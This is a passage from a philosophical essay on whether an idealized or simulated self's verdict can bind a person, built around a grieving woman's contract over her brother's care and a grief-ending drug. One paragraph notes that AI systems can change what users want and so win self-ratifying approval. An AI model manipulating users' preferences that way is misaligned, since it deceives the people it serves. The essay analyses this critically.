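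The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. If the parliament votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, ties all three plans at three points. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the rule respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of options only by how the members rank that pair, and gives no member the power to dictate the result.

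Horne is fairly confident that social choice theory, the study of such rules, can still supply one that works here. Radical options might also tend to cancel out, leaving something moderate. If the members could arrange the plans along a line, with each member liking plans less the further they were from her favorite, the middle member's favorite would beat every other plan. But in the woman's parliament, each plan is some member's last choice, so no such line exists.

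The selves might break the deadlock by trading. The devoted self could give way on the ward if the others agreed to refuse the drug. But the result would depend on which self had the stronger bargaining position, and it would be strange to call such a deal what the woman really wants.

Horne mainly objects that a person might hear the result of the vote and feel no pull toward it, without being irrational. The members who outvote the others may have reasons that don't fit together. The cautious self prefers the ward to home nursing because the ward protects the woman's health, while the impartial self prefers it because she could spend the time earning more money to give away. Their vote doesn't give her a reason that both selves accept.

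### Betting on agreement

None of this would matter much if the selves agreed. Smith expected fully rational people to converge, and one could hope, more modestly, that most reasonable procedures would reach roughly the same result. That hope is most plausible when the question is largely factual. If the woman only wanted to know which of two lives feels better from the inside, any simulated self who had lived both and remembered them accurately should give much the same answer. But whether the more pleasant life would be worth the loss of her grief is not a largely factual question, and nobody knows how far people's answers to it would converge.

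Someone might argue that she should still act as if reasonable procedures would converge. If they would, she misses the answer by sticking to her present convictions. If they wouldn't, no outcome is better than another, so she loses nothing by deferring.

The second half of this argument fails for anyone with firm convictions. If the procedures would reach different conclusions, a woman who defers gets whatever her run happens to reach, which may be the ward for her brother. By her own standards that is a loss, and there is no consensus among better-informed selves to correct her. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of convergence, deferring is worthwhile only if she would gain more than 2.3 times as much under convergence as she would lose, on average, without it. Someone with no settled view about how much to give to strangers, for example, has less to lose, so reflection is a better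 bet for her. The woman could therefore let the procedure settle the things she is unsure about and exclude her brother's care from it.

Her firmness doesn't make her right, since many slaveholders were firm too. If there is an independent truth about what she owes her brother, what looks to her like a loss might be an improvement she can't recognize. But if the procedures reach different answers, they aren't reliable guides to that truth either, so they give her little reason to abandon a conviction.

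A more relaxed response is to accept that the verdict is vague. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Similarly, the woman's idealized selves might disagree about the ward and the drug but all refuse to leave her brother with no care at all. She would then know that at least one choice is a mistake by all their standards. But she still wouldn't know which of the three plans to adopt, and her brother needs a place to sleep on Tuesday.

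### Letting the actual self choose

Horne would give the choice back to the woman. On this proposal, a person should follow the advice of the ideal self she would choose to be if she could see all her possible ideal selves. That self becomes a kind of trustee, who looks after her interests and doesn't have to follow her present preferences. This may seem odd, since it idealizes her and then lets her confused, ill-informed actual self decide. Horne replies that idealization has already made all the remaining candidates coherent and fully informed, so the choice among them is up to her. Greenie might choose a quiet career as a climate scientist, or she might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is what she has been looking for all along.

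The proposal works only if there is a definite fact about which self the woman would choose. If she would pick the devoted self after visiting her brother and the impartial self after reading about a famine, the proposal has only moved the indeterminacy to her choice.

It also gives little support to an irrevocable commitment. Horne considers someone who commits herself to one ideal self and later starts following another. By then, her ideal selves are idealizations of a person who has made a commitment, so they already account for what she has invested in it and how much she values sticking to things. If one of them still favors the change, she makes no mistake by changing. A woman who signs before the simulation runs never sees the candidate selves, so she gives up the choice that was supposed to settle which of them has authority over her.

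### What she has signed

The woman may think she has bound herself to what she would want if she thought it through. If no single verdict fits that description, she has bound herself to the result of one run of the procedure. That result depended on who she was on the day it started, the order in which she was given the reading, how many years it ran and, if several versions of her voted, the voting rule. Another company could have followed the same description just as faithfully and sent her brother somewhere else.

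That doesn't necessarily make the commitment foolish. People agree to binding arbitration knowing that a different arbitrator might rule differently. But they usually do it to end a dispute, and they don't think the ruling reveals what they wanted all along. The woman has no dispute to end, except possibly one with herself.

She could sign a narrower contract. The company would run the simulation a hundred times, from different starting points and with the material in different orders. It would act only where nearly all the runs agreed, and bring everything else back to her. She would then know that the verdict didn't depend on what the company had varied. But all hundred runs would start from versions of the same woman and use the same designers' idea of good reflection, so a flaw in either could affect every run and cause them to agree.

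## Can a verdict bind someone who cannot care about it?

Suppose the company runs the simulation a hundred times, and every run produces the verdict that the woman should take the drug that would end her grief. The company explains that her simulated selves all came to value a lightness that she has never felt and doesn't want. She isn't afraid of forgetting her son or tired of missing him, and after reading the explanation twice, she still doesn't want the drug at all.

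A person is *alienated* from a supposed good if it has no hold on anything she cares about or could come to care about. The objection to the verdict is this:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it can engage her.
2. Her ideal self may care about things that she can't care about.
3. So her ideal self may want things for her that can't engage her.
4. So what her ideal self wants for her need not be good for her.

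Premise 1 comes from Railton, who defends ideal advisors. In a passage that Kelley calls canonical, Railton says that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Lonnie-Plus is as rational and aware as anyone could be, so Railton can say that whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie meets the requirement. The objection needs a stricter requirement, that the actual person feel some attraction to what is said to be good for him.

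Being revolted by an outcome doesn't prove that someone is alienated from it. The woman might find the drug horrifying precisely because part of her longs for one quiet night, in which case it already appeals to her.

### Rosati's two levels

Connie Rosati gave the stricter version in a 1995 paper. As Norlin describes it, she considers someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

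A year later Rosati turned this into a requirement with two levels. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains that something can be good for a person, on this view, only if both of the following are true:

- Under ideal conditions for judging her own good, she would want it for her actual self, thinking of herself as about to step into her actual self's position.
- Under ordinary good conditions, she cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

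Ordinary good conditions are the ones most people are in most of the time, and they exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. A person can have some motivation to do something without being attracted to the thing itself. For example, a man who sees no point in exercise may still care that he would want himself to exercise if he knew more, and that gives him some motivation to start.

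The woman paid for the simulation because she cares what she would want after years of reflection. If she still cares when the verdict arrives, the second condition holds, even though the lightness doesn't appeal to her. The pull can be weak, and her wish to go on grieving may easily outweigh it. But the verdict still has some connection with her, unless reading it makes her stop caring what the simulated women want, as she might stop caring about the opinions of a friend who had joined a cult.

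Someone also has to decide whether her grief is an ordinary condition. If it counts as clinical depression, the company could dismiss her indifference as a symptom of what the drug would cure. That would be hard to defend, since she has run her brother's care for six years and made decisions she stands by. Still, she would be unwise to sign a contract that lets the company make the diagnosis.

Rosati also worried that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that it might give her repugnant traits. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes are beneficial, so the informed self keeps its authority. This reply is plausible for a better memory, but it doesn't help with a change in what the woman cares about, because she and her simulated self disagree about whether that change is beneficial.

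### Advice that someone could justify

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on premise 1. He asks what an advisor could reasonably want for the actual person. Railton's advisor is fully informed and good at getting what she wants, but neither trait makes her want what is good for the person she advises. A theorist can't stipulate that she is benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is what the theory is meant to define.

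Shemmer instead requires the advisor to minimally respect the person's autonomy. The advisor may recommend only what she could in principle justify to the person or to someone the person has good reason to trust. He says advice that fails this test "becomes an imposition".

Corrections of fact pass this test. If an advisor shows a man that his glass contains petrol, the man has a reason not to drink it because he already wants to live. But the test excludes a surprising amount. Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. In Shemmer's view, the taste of vanilla caused the new preference but didn't justify it, so the advisor has no reason to offer. The advisor might claim that vanilla gives exactly the same delight the man already gets from something else, but nobody can check that the two feelings match.

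In Shemmer's hardest case, a man hates gay people, and his hatred comes from deep feeling and not just from false beliefs. His informed self has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, and now respects gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. Most readers will think the first man would be better off if he changed too. But if he heard about the island, he would conclude that it had driven his informed self insane. The informed self can't justify the change to him, and so can't reasonably want it for him. Shemmer admits that this clashes with our intuitions about well-being, and concludes that we must give up either those intuitions or the attempt to define well-being by informed desires.

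Shemmer's argument works better against a definition than against taking advice. If someone points out that the ice cream eater wants to enjoy his dessert, Shemmer answers that a desire theory is supposed to explain what enjoyment is, so it can't assume the concept. But a man ordering dessert doesn't need a theory of enjoyment. If his informed self has been right about twenty other flavors, it would be sensible for him to try the vanilla. The woman has no such record to help her judge whether her grief is worth keeping.

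Shemmer's test also gives a reason to be wary of signing early. A woman who waits for the verdict can ask for a justification and show it to her sister or her doctor. If she gives up her veto without requiring a justification, the company might carry out a verdict that nobody could justify to anyone she trusts.

### Does a person's good have to engage her?

Van der Deijl, in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?* (2022), says Premise 1 is one of the main attractions of subjective theories of well-being. Dorsey, in *Why should Welfare ‘Fit’?* (2017), says that virtually everyone finds the premise plausible but that we have surprisingly little reason to believe it. He tries to supply a better reason.

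In *Internalism about a person's good*, Sarch (2010) thinks we should reject the internalist requirement. He contends that all five of Rosati's arguments for some version of it fail. He agrees that her two-level version is the best one, but argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

Hawkins has her own reason for doubting the two-level version, which needs ideal conditions that reliably reveal a person's good and that everyone, in ordinary conditions, accepts as authoritative. People disagree about which conditions those are. Her character Miserable Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. Maud might care a great deal about what she would want after a month of prayer and not at all about what she would want with full information. If full information is what would reveal her good, she doesn't accept the conditions that reveal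 it as authoritative, and a requirement on everybody's good can't have exceptions.

Defenders of ideal advisors can use Premise 1 against theories on which friendship, say, benefits even a person who sees nothing in it. But the premise also threatens the verdicts of ideal selves, and if defenders give it up, they lose one of their main reasons for starting from what people want rather than from a list of good things.

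Hawkins keeps a weaker requirement, which applies only to goods a person already has. Samia, a newspaper writer, gets no pleasure from writing, finds it draining and sees no value in it, so it is hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her now. But a choice can be good for someone because of what it will lead to, even if nothing about it motivates her when she makes it. Hawkins's example is Miserable Martha, an artist whose recurring depressions improve her work. Medication would end them, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her much less creative. She could then have healthy relationships, which she can't have now, and succeed at other things. Hawkins supposes this would be the better life, but thinks an accurate description of it might leave Martha completely unmoved, even between depressions.

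In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* (2023), Fanciullo also defends a requirement of engagement, by which he means a positive feeling or similar stance in connection with the proposed good. He argues that hedonists, desire theorists and believers in objective goods should all accept this requirement, and that it rules out several well-known theories.

Martha's case closely resembles the woman's. If the woman would love the lightness once she had it, her present indifference doesn't show that it wouldn't be good for her. But Hawkins's requirement is only a necessary condition, and a drug that made people content with anything would allow any outcome to meet it. Hawkins also doubts that a fully informed self would reliably recognize a person's good. So the woman can't rule out the verdict just because she doesn't care about it now, though she has been given little reason to believe it.

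The objection is much stronger if she wouldn't respond to the lightness even after taking the drug. The company would then have replaced something she values with something she never comes to value, and it is hard to see how that would benefit her.

### Galaxy Joe and Voldemort

Full information might require a much stranger mind than a few simulated years would produce. In one thought experiment, a man named Joe meets a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing in complicated patterns off tiny mirrored machines that are computing something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but when Joe asks whether it's conscious, the closest short answer is no. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be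 a ridiculously serious mistake.

Joe may still benefit from things he can't understand, just as a dog can benefit from an injection without knowing why the vet is giving it. But the vet is thinking about the dog's pain and appetite, which already matter to the dog. Nobody deciding whether to put down an old dog would ask what it would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy, because we would learn very little about the dog from the wishes of such a creature. If Galaxy Joe's world is good for Joe, something must connect those machines to what Joe cares about. "A bit like happiness" is a poor attempt to describe that connection, and Joe can reasonably choose the puppies.

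Another man was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the murderous villain of the Harry Potter books. He would understand that self's verdicts, but he also seemed to think he would have to accept them. But a friend argued that what the man would become under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and that he has to decide how to respond to it. He can reject this Voldemort-like self and the parts of himself that produced it, even if every procedure he trusts would lead there. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing them, and a counterfactual self can't make that choice for them.

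The friend is right that a counterfactual self doesn't bind anyone. A woman who would have sold her house last year if she'd had an offer hasn't sold it. But the woman with the simulation has signed a contract. If anything binds her, it's her signature, and the company can't defend holding her to the verdict by saying she really wanted this all along.

If people can reject any verdict they dislike, though, it's hard to see how they could be wrong about their own values. A man who chased promotions for thirty years may say at sixty that he was wrong about what mattered, and he doesn't mean that his tastes have changed. The friend's view can allow for many mistakes of this sort. A man devoted to making his puppy happy is mistaken by his own standards if the puppy is actually an unconscious robot. So is a woman who throws herself into a cause only to impress someone, if she would disown her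 enthusiasm once she noticed her motive. The man who chased promotions was also wrong by his own standards if he cared about his children all along and neglected them. But if he truly cared about nothing but promotions, the friend would have to say that his values have changed and that his earlier ones weren't mistaken. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to think that there is an independent truth about what matters, which the younger man missed.

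The other man also shouldn't ignore what he has learned about himself. If careful reflection would turn him into a Voldemort, he should find out which step causes the change. Perhaps the simulation wore out his sympathy by showing him a million deaths. Or perhaps he is kind only because he has never had any power, in which case he should be careful about accepting it.

Cruel people could also use the freedom to reject an idealized self. A real Voldemort might learn that his idealized self is gentle and would release his prisoners, and he could reject that self just as easily.

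### When somebody else pays

An American slaveholder in 1850 could have used most of these arguments. Suppose someone had told him that his idealized self would free the people he enslaved, but he didn't care what that self would want, and nobody he trusted could justify the advice to him. Freeing them might even have made his own life worse. None of this would have weakened the case for abolition, which rested on what slavery did to the people he enslaved, not on what was good for him.

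Premise 1 is plausible because a benefit has to be good *for* someone, and it's odd to suppose that something could benefit a person who never sees any value in it. But claims against a person don't depend on whether she sees value in meeting them. The tactless woman in Rosati's example may have no interest in becoming kinder, and perhaps kindness wouldn't be good for her, but she still hurts her friends and they can still complain. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from the motives he already has. Even if Williams is right and the slaveholder has no reason to free anyone, he is still cruel and other people still have reason to stop him.

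People can also be alienated from morality. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes the feeling that morality is "an alien set of demands", remote from what we care about. He suggests that we can reduce this feeling by addressing other kinds of alienation that morality may cause. That is a reason to help someone who feels this way, but it doesn't release him from what he owes to others. *An Individual Reality, Separate from Oneself* adds that inner harmony isn't enough, because a full response to alienation must also consider how we live among other people. A slaveholder, for example, could be at peace with himself but cut off from everyone he owned.

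So if the verdict is that the woman should move her brother to the public ward and give the money to strangers, she can't answer it by saying that she feels nothing for them. Without the money, they would die whether she cares or not. But it doesn't follow that she should obey. The slaveholder's idealized self wanted him to stop harming people in his power, whereas hers wants her to make life much worse for a man who depends on her. Her brother took no part in the simulation. If Shemmer's test protects her from advice that nobody could justify to her, a similar test should protect him, and she can't waive it for him by signing.

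The strangers can also ask for a justification if she refuses to help them. Whether their claim outweighs her brother's depends partly on whether withdrawing care from someone who relies on it is worse than failing to rescue people who never had it. Her simulated self presumably has an opinion about that, and after years of study it may be a good one, but it gets no extra authority from being hers. Being a version of her matters when the question is what is good for her, because the answer may depend on what she cares about. What she owes her brother doesn't depend on that in the same way, so here her simulated self is one thoughtful advisor among others.

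The slaveholder could have learned what was wrong with slavery without a simulation, by reading Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of his own enslavement. Likewise, before the woman gives anyone the power to move her brother, she can visit the ward and ask him what he would lose by living there.

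## Does the approval of a transformed self justify the transformation?

Suppose thousands of bereaved people have already taken the drug that would end the woman's grief. The company surveys them, and 95 in 100 say they are glad they took it. Her simulated selves approve of it too. The company tells her that she will be grateful in a year, whatever she feels now.

She can't dismiss this, because people often choose well by asking what they will be glad of later. But the drug changes what its users care about, and everyone who answers the survey has already undergone that change.

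### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, asks her readers to imagine a one-time chance to become vampires through a painless bite. They would gain immortal strength and new senses and look fantastic in everything they wore, but they would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, which now comes from cows and chickens. All their friends have done it and love it, but say you have to be a vampire to know what is so good about it.

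The philosopher Paul calls this a *transformative experience*. It teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* treats these effects separately, since one can occur without the other. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like but doesn't change her core preferences. Having a first child, Paul's main real-life example, usually does both.

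The new knowledge creates an epistemic problem, one about what a person can know. Under decision theory, she should rate each possible outcome, multiply each rating by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience* that Paul thinks the rating depends partly on what it would be like to live the outcome, which a person finds out by imagining herself in it. She can't do that for a kind of experience she has never had, so she can't rate the outcome, and the missing rating might outweigh everything she does know.

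Even someone who knew exactly what a transformed life would be like would have to decide whether to judge it by their present preferences or by the ones they would come to have. Paul describes a man who loves being childless and doesn't want children. Suppose all the research shows that, as a parent, he would rate parenthood far above his present life. If he goes by those future ratings, he has to replace himself with someone he doesn't want to be, but if he goes by his present preferences, he turns down a life he would have thought much better.

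Paul's own advice is to ask whether you want to discover who you will become, but according to Villiger this found little favor. The advice doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, and if an unknown experience can outweigh everything else that matters, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Curiosity might be a reason for the woman to try the drug, but it would be a terrible reason to move her brother to a public ward.

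### An advisor who has tried everything

An ideal advisor has already had the experiences, but she may not solve the epistemic problem, because she can't pass on what they revealed to her. Villiger counts Sobel and Rosati, two critics of ideal advisors, among the philosophers who discussed transformative experiences before Paul. Sobel wrote that a revelatory experience can show us the significance of facts we already knew but had been "dead" to. If the woman asks why life without grief is better, the advisor may have to answer, as the vampires do, that the woman would need to feel it for herself. Paul thinks it suspect to rely only on the vampires' word, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

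The personal problem gets worse as the advisor gains experience. Even if she can still rank the lives, which Rosati doubted, her experiences may have given her the preferences she ranks them by. Amnesia between lives wouldn't help once her memories came back. The woman may then learn more from the ranking about how the experiences changed the advisor than about which life is better.

Ruth Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that any of this threatens standard theories of rational choice. A theorist could tell people to follow their present preferences while accounting for what they know about their future ones. Or she could posit a "master" ranking, the one a person's ideal self would have if it knew every relevant fact, and use it to decide between that person's present and future preferences. Chang is right that the formal theory can work with any consistent ranking. But the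 master ranking doesn't help the woman, who wanted to know why she should trust her ideal self's preferences.

### Asking people who have done it

Many philosophers think there is a simpler solution to the epistemic problem: asking people who have had the experience. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is unimaginable to people who haven't tried it. She had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend with a new baby, and loving her own child felt much as she had expected. She also argues that people can choose an experience rationally without being able to imagine it. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. Each reports an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, their lives seem more fulfilling afterward, and they don't seem deluded. Harman thinks it would be rational to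 open the box without any idea of what the experience is like.

People can also use probabilities to partly make up for not knowing what a transformation will be like. Chang discusses Mike May, who regained some of his sight after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he could have guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that seeing would be thrilling and a 35 percent chance that it would be confusing and depressing. He had been thrilled, confused and depressed before, so he could roughly rate those outcomes. There is some evidence that people can make such forecasts. Villiger cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

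Paul replies that a choice based on other people's ratings isn't authentic, because the person choosing hasn't assigned the values herself. This seems too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rachel McKinnon's argument that some trans people's lives before transition are so miserable that they can rationally choose to transition without knowing what it will be like. Their choice doesn't seem inauthentic.

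However, testimony helps only if the witnesses are similar enough to the listener. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Sarah Moss, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't assume she has a 50 percent chance of finding childbirth miraculous. The company's survey has the same weakness. Most people who took the drug presumably wanted their grief to end, and the grieving woman doesn't, so she may learn little about herself from the 95 percent.

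Suppose the company finds people who felt exactly as she does, took the drug reluctantly, and are now glad. This would do much to solve the epistemic problem. But Harman stipulated that the people who opened the box don't seem deluded, and nobody has yet shown that the drug's users are reliable judges of their own change.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines the inference the company wants the woman to make. This inference often works. For example, Harman realized one evening that she would be glad the next day if she wrote instead of going to a movie, and concluded that she should write.

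Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who wonders whether to have a baby. If she does, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby now. Harman also describes someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority, but who knows that joining the Army Reserves would make her tough and respectful and that she would come to value those traits. Harman thinks this isn't a good argument for joining either. Her most controversial case is about parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, they will come to love a deaf adult whose character and friendships owe a great deal to being deaf, and they will be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because she believes deafness is worse for the child. Many deaf people reject that belief, but the teenager's case supports Harman's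 point without it.

The teenage mother's later gladness is reasonable. She loves her child, and if she had waited, she would have had a different one. She can admit that her life would have gone better that way and still not wish that she had waited. In other cases the gladness would be irrational. Harman describes a drug that makes people choose things that seriously harm them and feel happy about it, and she sets such cases aside.

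The inference seems to rely on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging value. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given question doesn't change. But a reasonable preference can depend on whom a person loves, which can change. Before she conceives, the teenager doesn't yet have the love for her child that would make the preference reasonable.

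Harman would be glad of an evening of writing because it really would be better, so her gladness is evidence for choosing it. Gladness stops being good evidence when it comes from attachment to somebody, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Its strength is not a reliable guide either. In Harman's example, Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make all of them considerably worse off, but she would be far more intensely glad of the fifth child than of having stopped at four.

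A year after taking the drug, the woman might have a new partner and find it hard to identify with someone who cried in supermarkets. She could reasonably be glad she took it. If she refuses, she will probably be glad of that too, because she will still see grieving as how she loves her son. A survey of people who turned the drug down would be as useful to her as the company's survey of people who took it. If both groups are glad, she can't learn from their gladness which life is better.

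### Counting all the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to proceed when a person's selves disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each past, present and future self rates the possible outcomes. The person gives each self a weight, combines the weighted ratings, and chooses the option with the highest expected total. Suppose the ratings for the woman, out of 10, are these:

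| Self | Life with the drug | Life without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Past self, soon after the funeral | 1 | 7 |
| Present self | 2 | 7 |
| Future self, as that choice would make her | 9 | 6 |

If the past self gets 20 percent of the weight, the present self 50 percent and the future self 30 percent, the drug scores 0.2 + 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.9. Refusing scores 1.4 + 3.5 + 1.8 = 6.7, so she should refuse. If the weights are 10, 20 and 70 percent, the drug scores higher, at 6.8 to 6.3. The method can also handle uncertainty about her future preferences. With these second weights, a one in ten chance that she will rate her life with the drug at 2 instead of 9 lowers the expected future rating to 8.3 and the drug's score to 6.31, almost the same as the 6.3 for refusing.

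The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer depends on the weights, and each self may favor different ones. If selves were weighted by how long they last, the future self of anyone with decades to live would get most of the weight. The selves' ratings also need a common scale, the same problem that arose earlier in combining idealized selves. Pettigrew offers a way to match the scales, but Paul doubts that such comparisons mean much. Paul also objects that the method has a person treat her future self as a third party whose interests she must balance against her own.

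The biggest problem for the woman is that the 9 counts in full, however it came about. If the company changed the drug so that everyone who took it rated their new life at 10, the case for taking it would get stronger, even if the change only made people easier to please. Pettigrew could give less weight to selves that a drug had made easy to please, but he would then need to say which changes deserve the discount, and he can't determine that from the ratings.

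### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, considers people who change their values gradually and on purpose. For example, someone goes to concerts because she wants to love classical music, though she doesn't yet hear much in it. She can't derive the value of music from what she already cares about, but she isn't acting at random, because she has an inkling that the music is valuable. Callard calls this *aspiration*. Other theories give authority to the earlier self, who approves of a change or commits to it. Callard gives it to the later self and considers the earlier self only "the borrower" of authority. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, whose standards determine whether her early efforts succeed or fail.

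Callard also thinks that aspirants have to do the learning themselves, so this doesn't favor the simulated woman just because she is further along. A patient can leave her cure to a doctor because she already knows she wants to be well, but an aspirant can't be sure she wants the new value until she has acquired it. The simulation does the learning for the woman, and the drug skips it. If she has an inkling that her grief has become a way of hiding from people, she could instead clear out her son's room or go away for a weekend, and see whether the idea grows on her.

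A drawback of Callard's view is that it gives authority to someone who doesn't exist yet and may turn out to be a fool. Like the music lover, a cult recruit can start with an inkling, work hard at it, and say years later that this was what he was after all along. To distinguish the two, we need some reason to think there is more to appreciate in music than in the cult.

Chang proposes that a choice can itself transform the person who makes it. She thinks that facts about the options usually settle what we have reason to do, but that sometimes these reasons run out. Two lives may be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. A person can then commit herself to some feature of one life, and her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. On her view, commitment can create such a reason only when the other reasons have run out, so people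 can't make just any choice reasonable by committing to it. For example, someone whom parenthood would make suicidal can't make it a reasonable choice this way.

If grieving and not grieving are on a par for the woman, she can commit to grieving and become someone who has most reason to refuse the drug. Her simulated self can't make that commitment for her. She doesn't make it by signing in advance either, because she doesn't know which life she would be committing to. But Chang's proposal depends on the disputed idea that an act of will can create reasons. It also applies only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, and the reasons for and against moving her brother seem to settle it.

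### When the process creates its own supporters

An old clown from the Fratellini family once explained on French television why good young clowns had become so rare. When he was a child, he said, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) asks whether the father could have justified this by correctly predicting that his son would be grateful. He obviously couldn't. Breaking the boy's legs also ruled out many other lives he might have led, so it is hard to tell whether he valued his walk or had just made the best of it.

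Howard also discusses a case from Rawls in which a psychiatrist wants to give a patient a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make her abandon a philosophical belief. Afterward she will endorse both the new belief and the treatment. If asked why the treatment is permissible, the psychiatrist can say that she will be glad of it, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have treated her.

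The patient's endorsement is an example of *self-ratification*, in which a process is approved by the self it produces. AI systems that change what their users want can gain approval this way too. Yudkowsky has used the example of heroin. Someone addicted to it wants more, but that is no reason to inject a person who isn't addicted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that would turn its reader into an egoist. A generous man who knows this can expect to finish the novel thinking that generosity is for suckers and pleased to have found out, but that gives him no reason to read it. Carlsmith also uses the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they would enjoy. If everyone inside wants to stay, that may only show that the machine is good at making people want to stay.

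Approval is weak evidence in these cases because good and bad processes both produce it. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the simulation teaches honestly and a 20 percent chance that it manipulates. She expects 90 percent of the selves produced by an honest simulation to approve, since some people learn things they wish they hadn't, and 99 percent of those produced by a manipulative one. When she hears that her simulated self approves, her confidence that the process is honest should fall slightly, from 80 percent to about 78. If her simulated self had been sorry, her confidence should have risen to about 98 percent, though the regret would not have been a reason to take the drug. Unanimous approval from a hundred runs might worry her even more, if she had expected an honest process to leave some of the selves with doubts.

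A value is not suspect just because a treatment caused it. Howard points out that all our values have causes, many of which we didn't choose. A child who hated piano lessons may grow up to love music and thank her parents, and she can say what is good about music without mentioning the lessons. Rawls's patient might also be able to defend her new belief with reasons that don't depend on the treatment. Howard concludes that predicted gladness is never enough by itself. People who decide for others should compare how those others would feel under every alternative, and look for something further that the gladness indicates.

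### Telling insight from manipulation

One test is whether the same process would have instilled any other view just as well. Sleep deprivation and flattery can lead a recruit to almost any creed, but a proof that there is no largest prime number can't easily persuade anyone that there is one. The company could run the simulation again with friends who think that grief is noble. If the simulated woman now wants to keep her grief, her friends probably changed her mind the first time, rather than anything she learned about living without it. But the test doesn't always give a clear answer. The egoist novelist could presumably have written an equally moving novel about kindness. Frederick Douglass wrote so well that he might have made a bad cause sound good, yet his readers learned something true about slavery. The important question is how far the persuasion depends on the facts, which can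 be hard to measure.

It also seems important that each step be acceptable to the self before it. Heroin fails this test at the first injection if the person doesn't want to be an addict. But a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a dreadful result. Suppose the simulated woman cuts her brother's nursing budget by 2 percent at a time, and each time the woman who made the last cut accepts another. After a hundred cuts he has about 13 percent of the money left, which the woman who started would never have agreed to. This problem is less serious if she can see the whole path before she starts. Even then, the test can exclude real insights, because people sometimes learn the most from experiences they would have refused, such as the two weeks that the man who hated gay people spent on an island with one.

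A final test is whether the change survives knowledge of its cause. If the simulated woman discovers that she came to want the drug because she was tired of arguing with her friends, she may stop wanting it, which would be good evidence that she hadn't learned anything. But if she still wants it, that is much weaker evidence that she had. Many addicts know why they want heroin and want it anyway. The old clown knew what his father had done to him and blessed him for it. A competent brainwasher would make sure that his victims could hear the whole story and feel only gratitude.

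A process that fails one of these tests needs an explanation, but a process that passes all of them could still be manipulative, or could reach the wrong conclusion without manipulation. The tests are also unreliable if only the transformed self applies them, since the process may have changed her idea of what counts as manipulation. Somebody who hasn't been through the process should also check the record. The woman could ask the company for a log of the simulated years and give it to her sister. If the log shows that the simulated woman came to approve of the drug in the week her friends stopped returning her calls, her sister will have reason to suspect that loneliness changed her mind.

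## Is revulsion evidence that the procedure has gone wrong?

Suppose the woman's sister reads the log of the simulated years and finds nothing suspicious. The simulated woman kept her friends, heard good arguments on every side, and concluded that the real woman should move her brother to the public ward and give the money to strangers. The real woman reads this and feels sick, though she can't point to a mistake. Is her horror a reason to think the simulation made one?

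On the evidential reading, revulsion can be evidence that the procedure has gone wrong. The procedure's verdict and her revulsion are both indicators of what she owes her brother, and they conflict. How much weight each deserves depends on how often it is wrong.

### Trusting a later self

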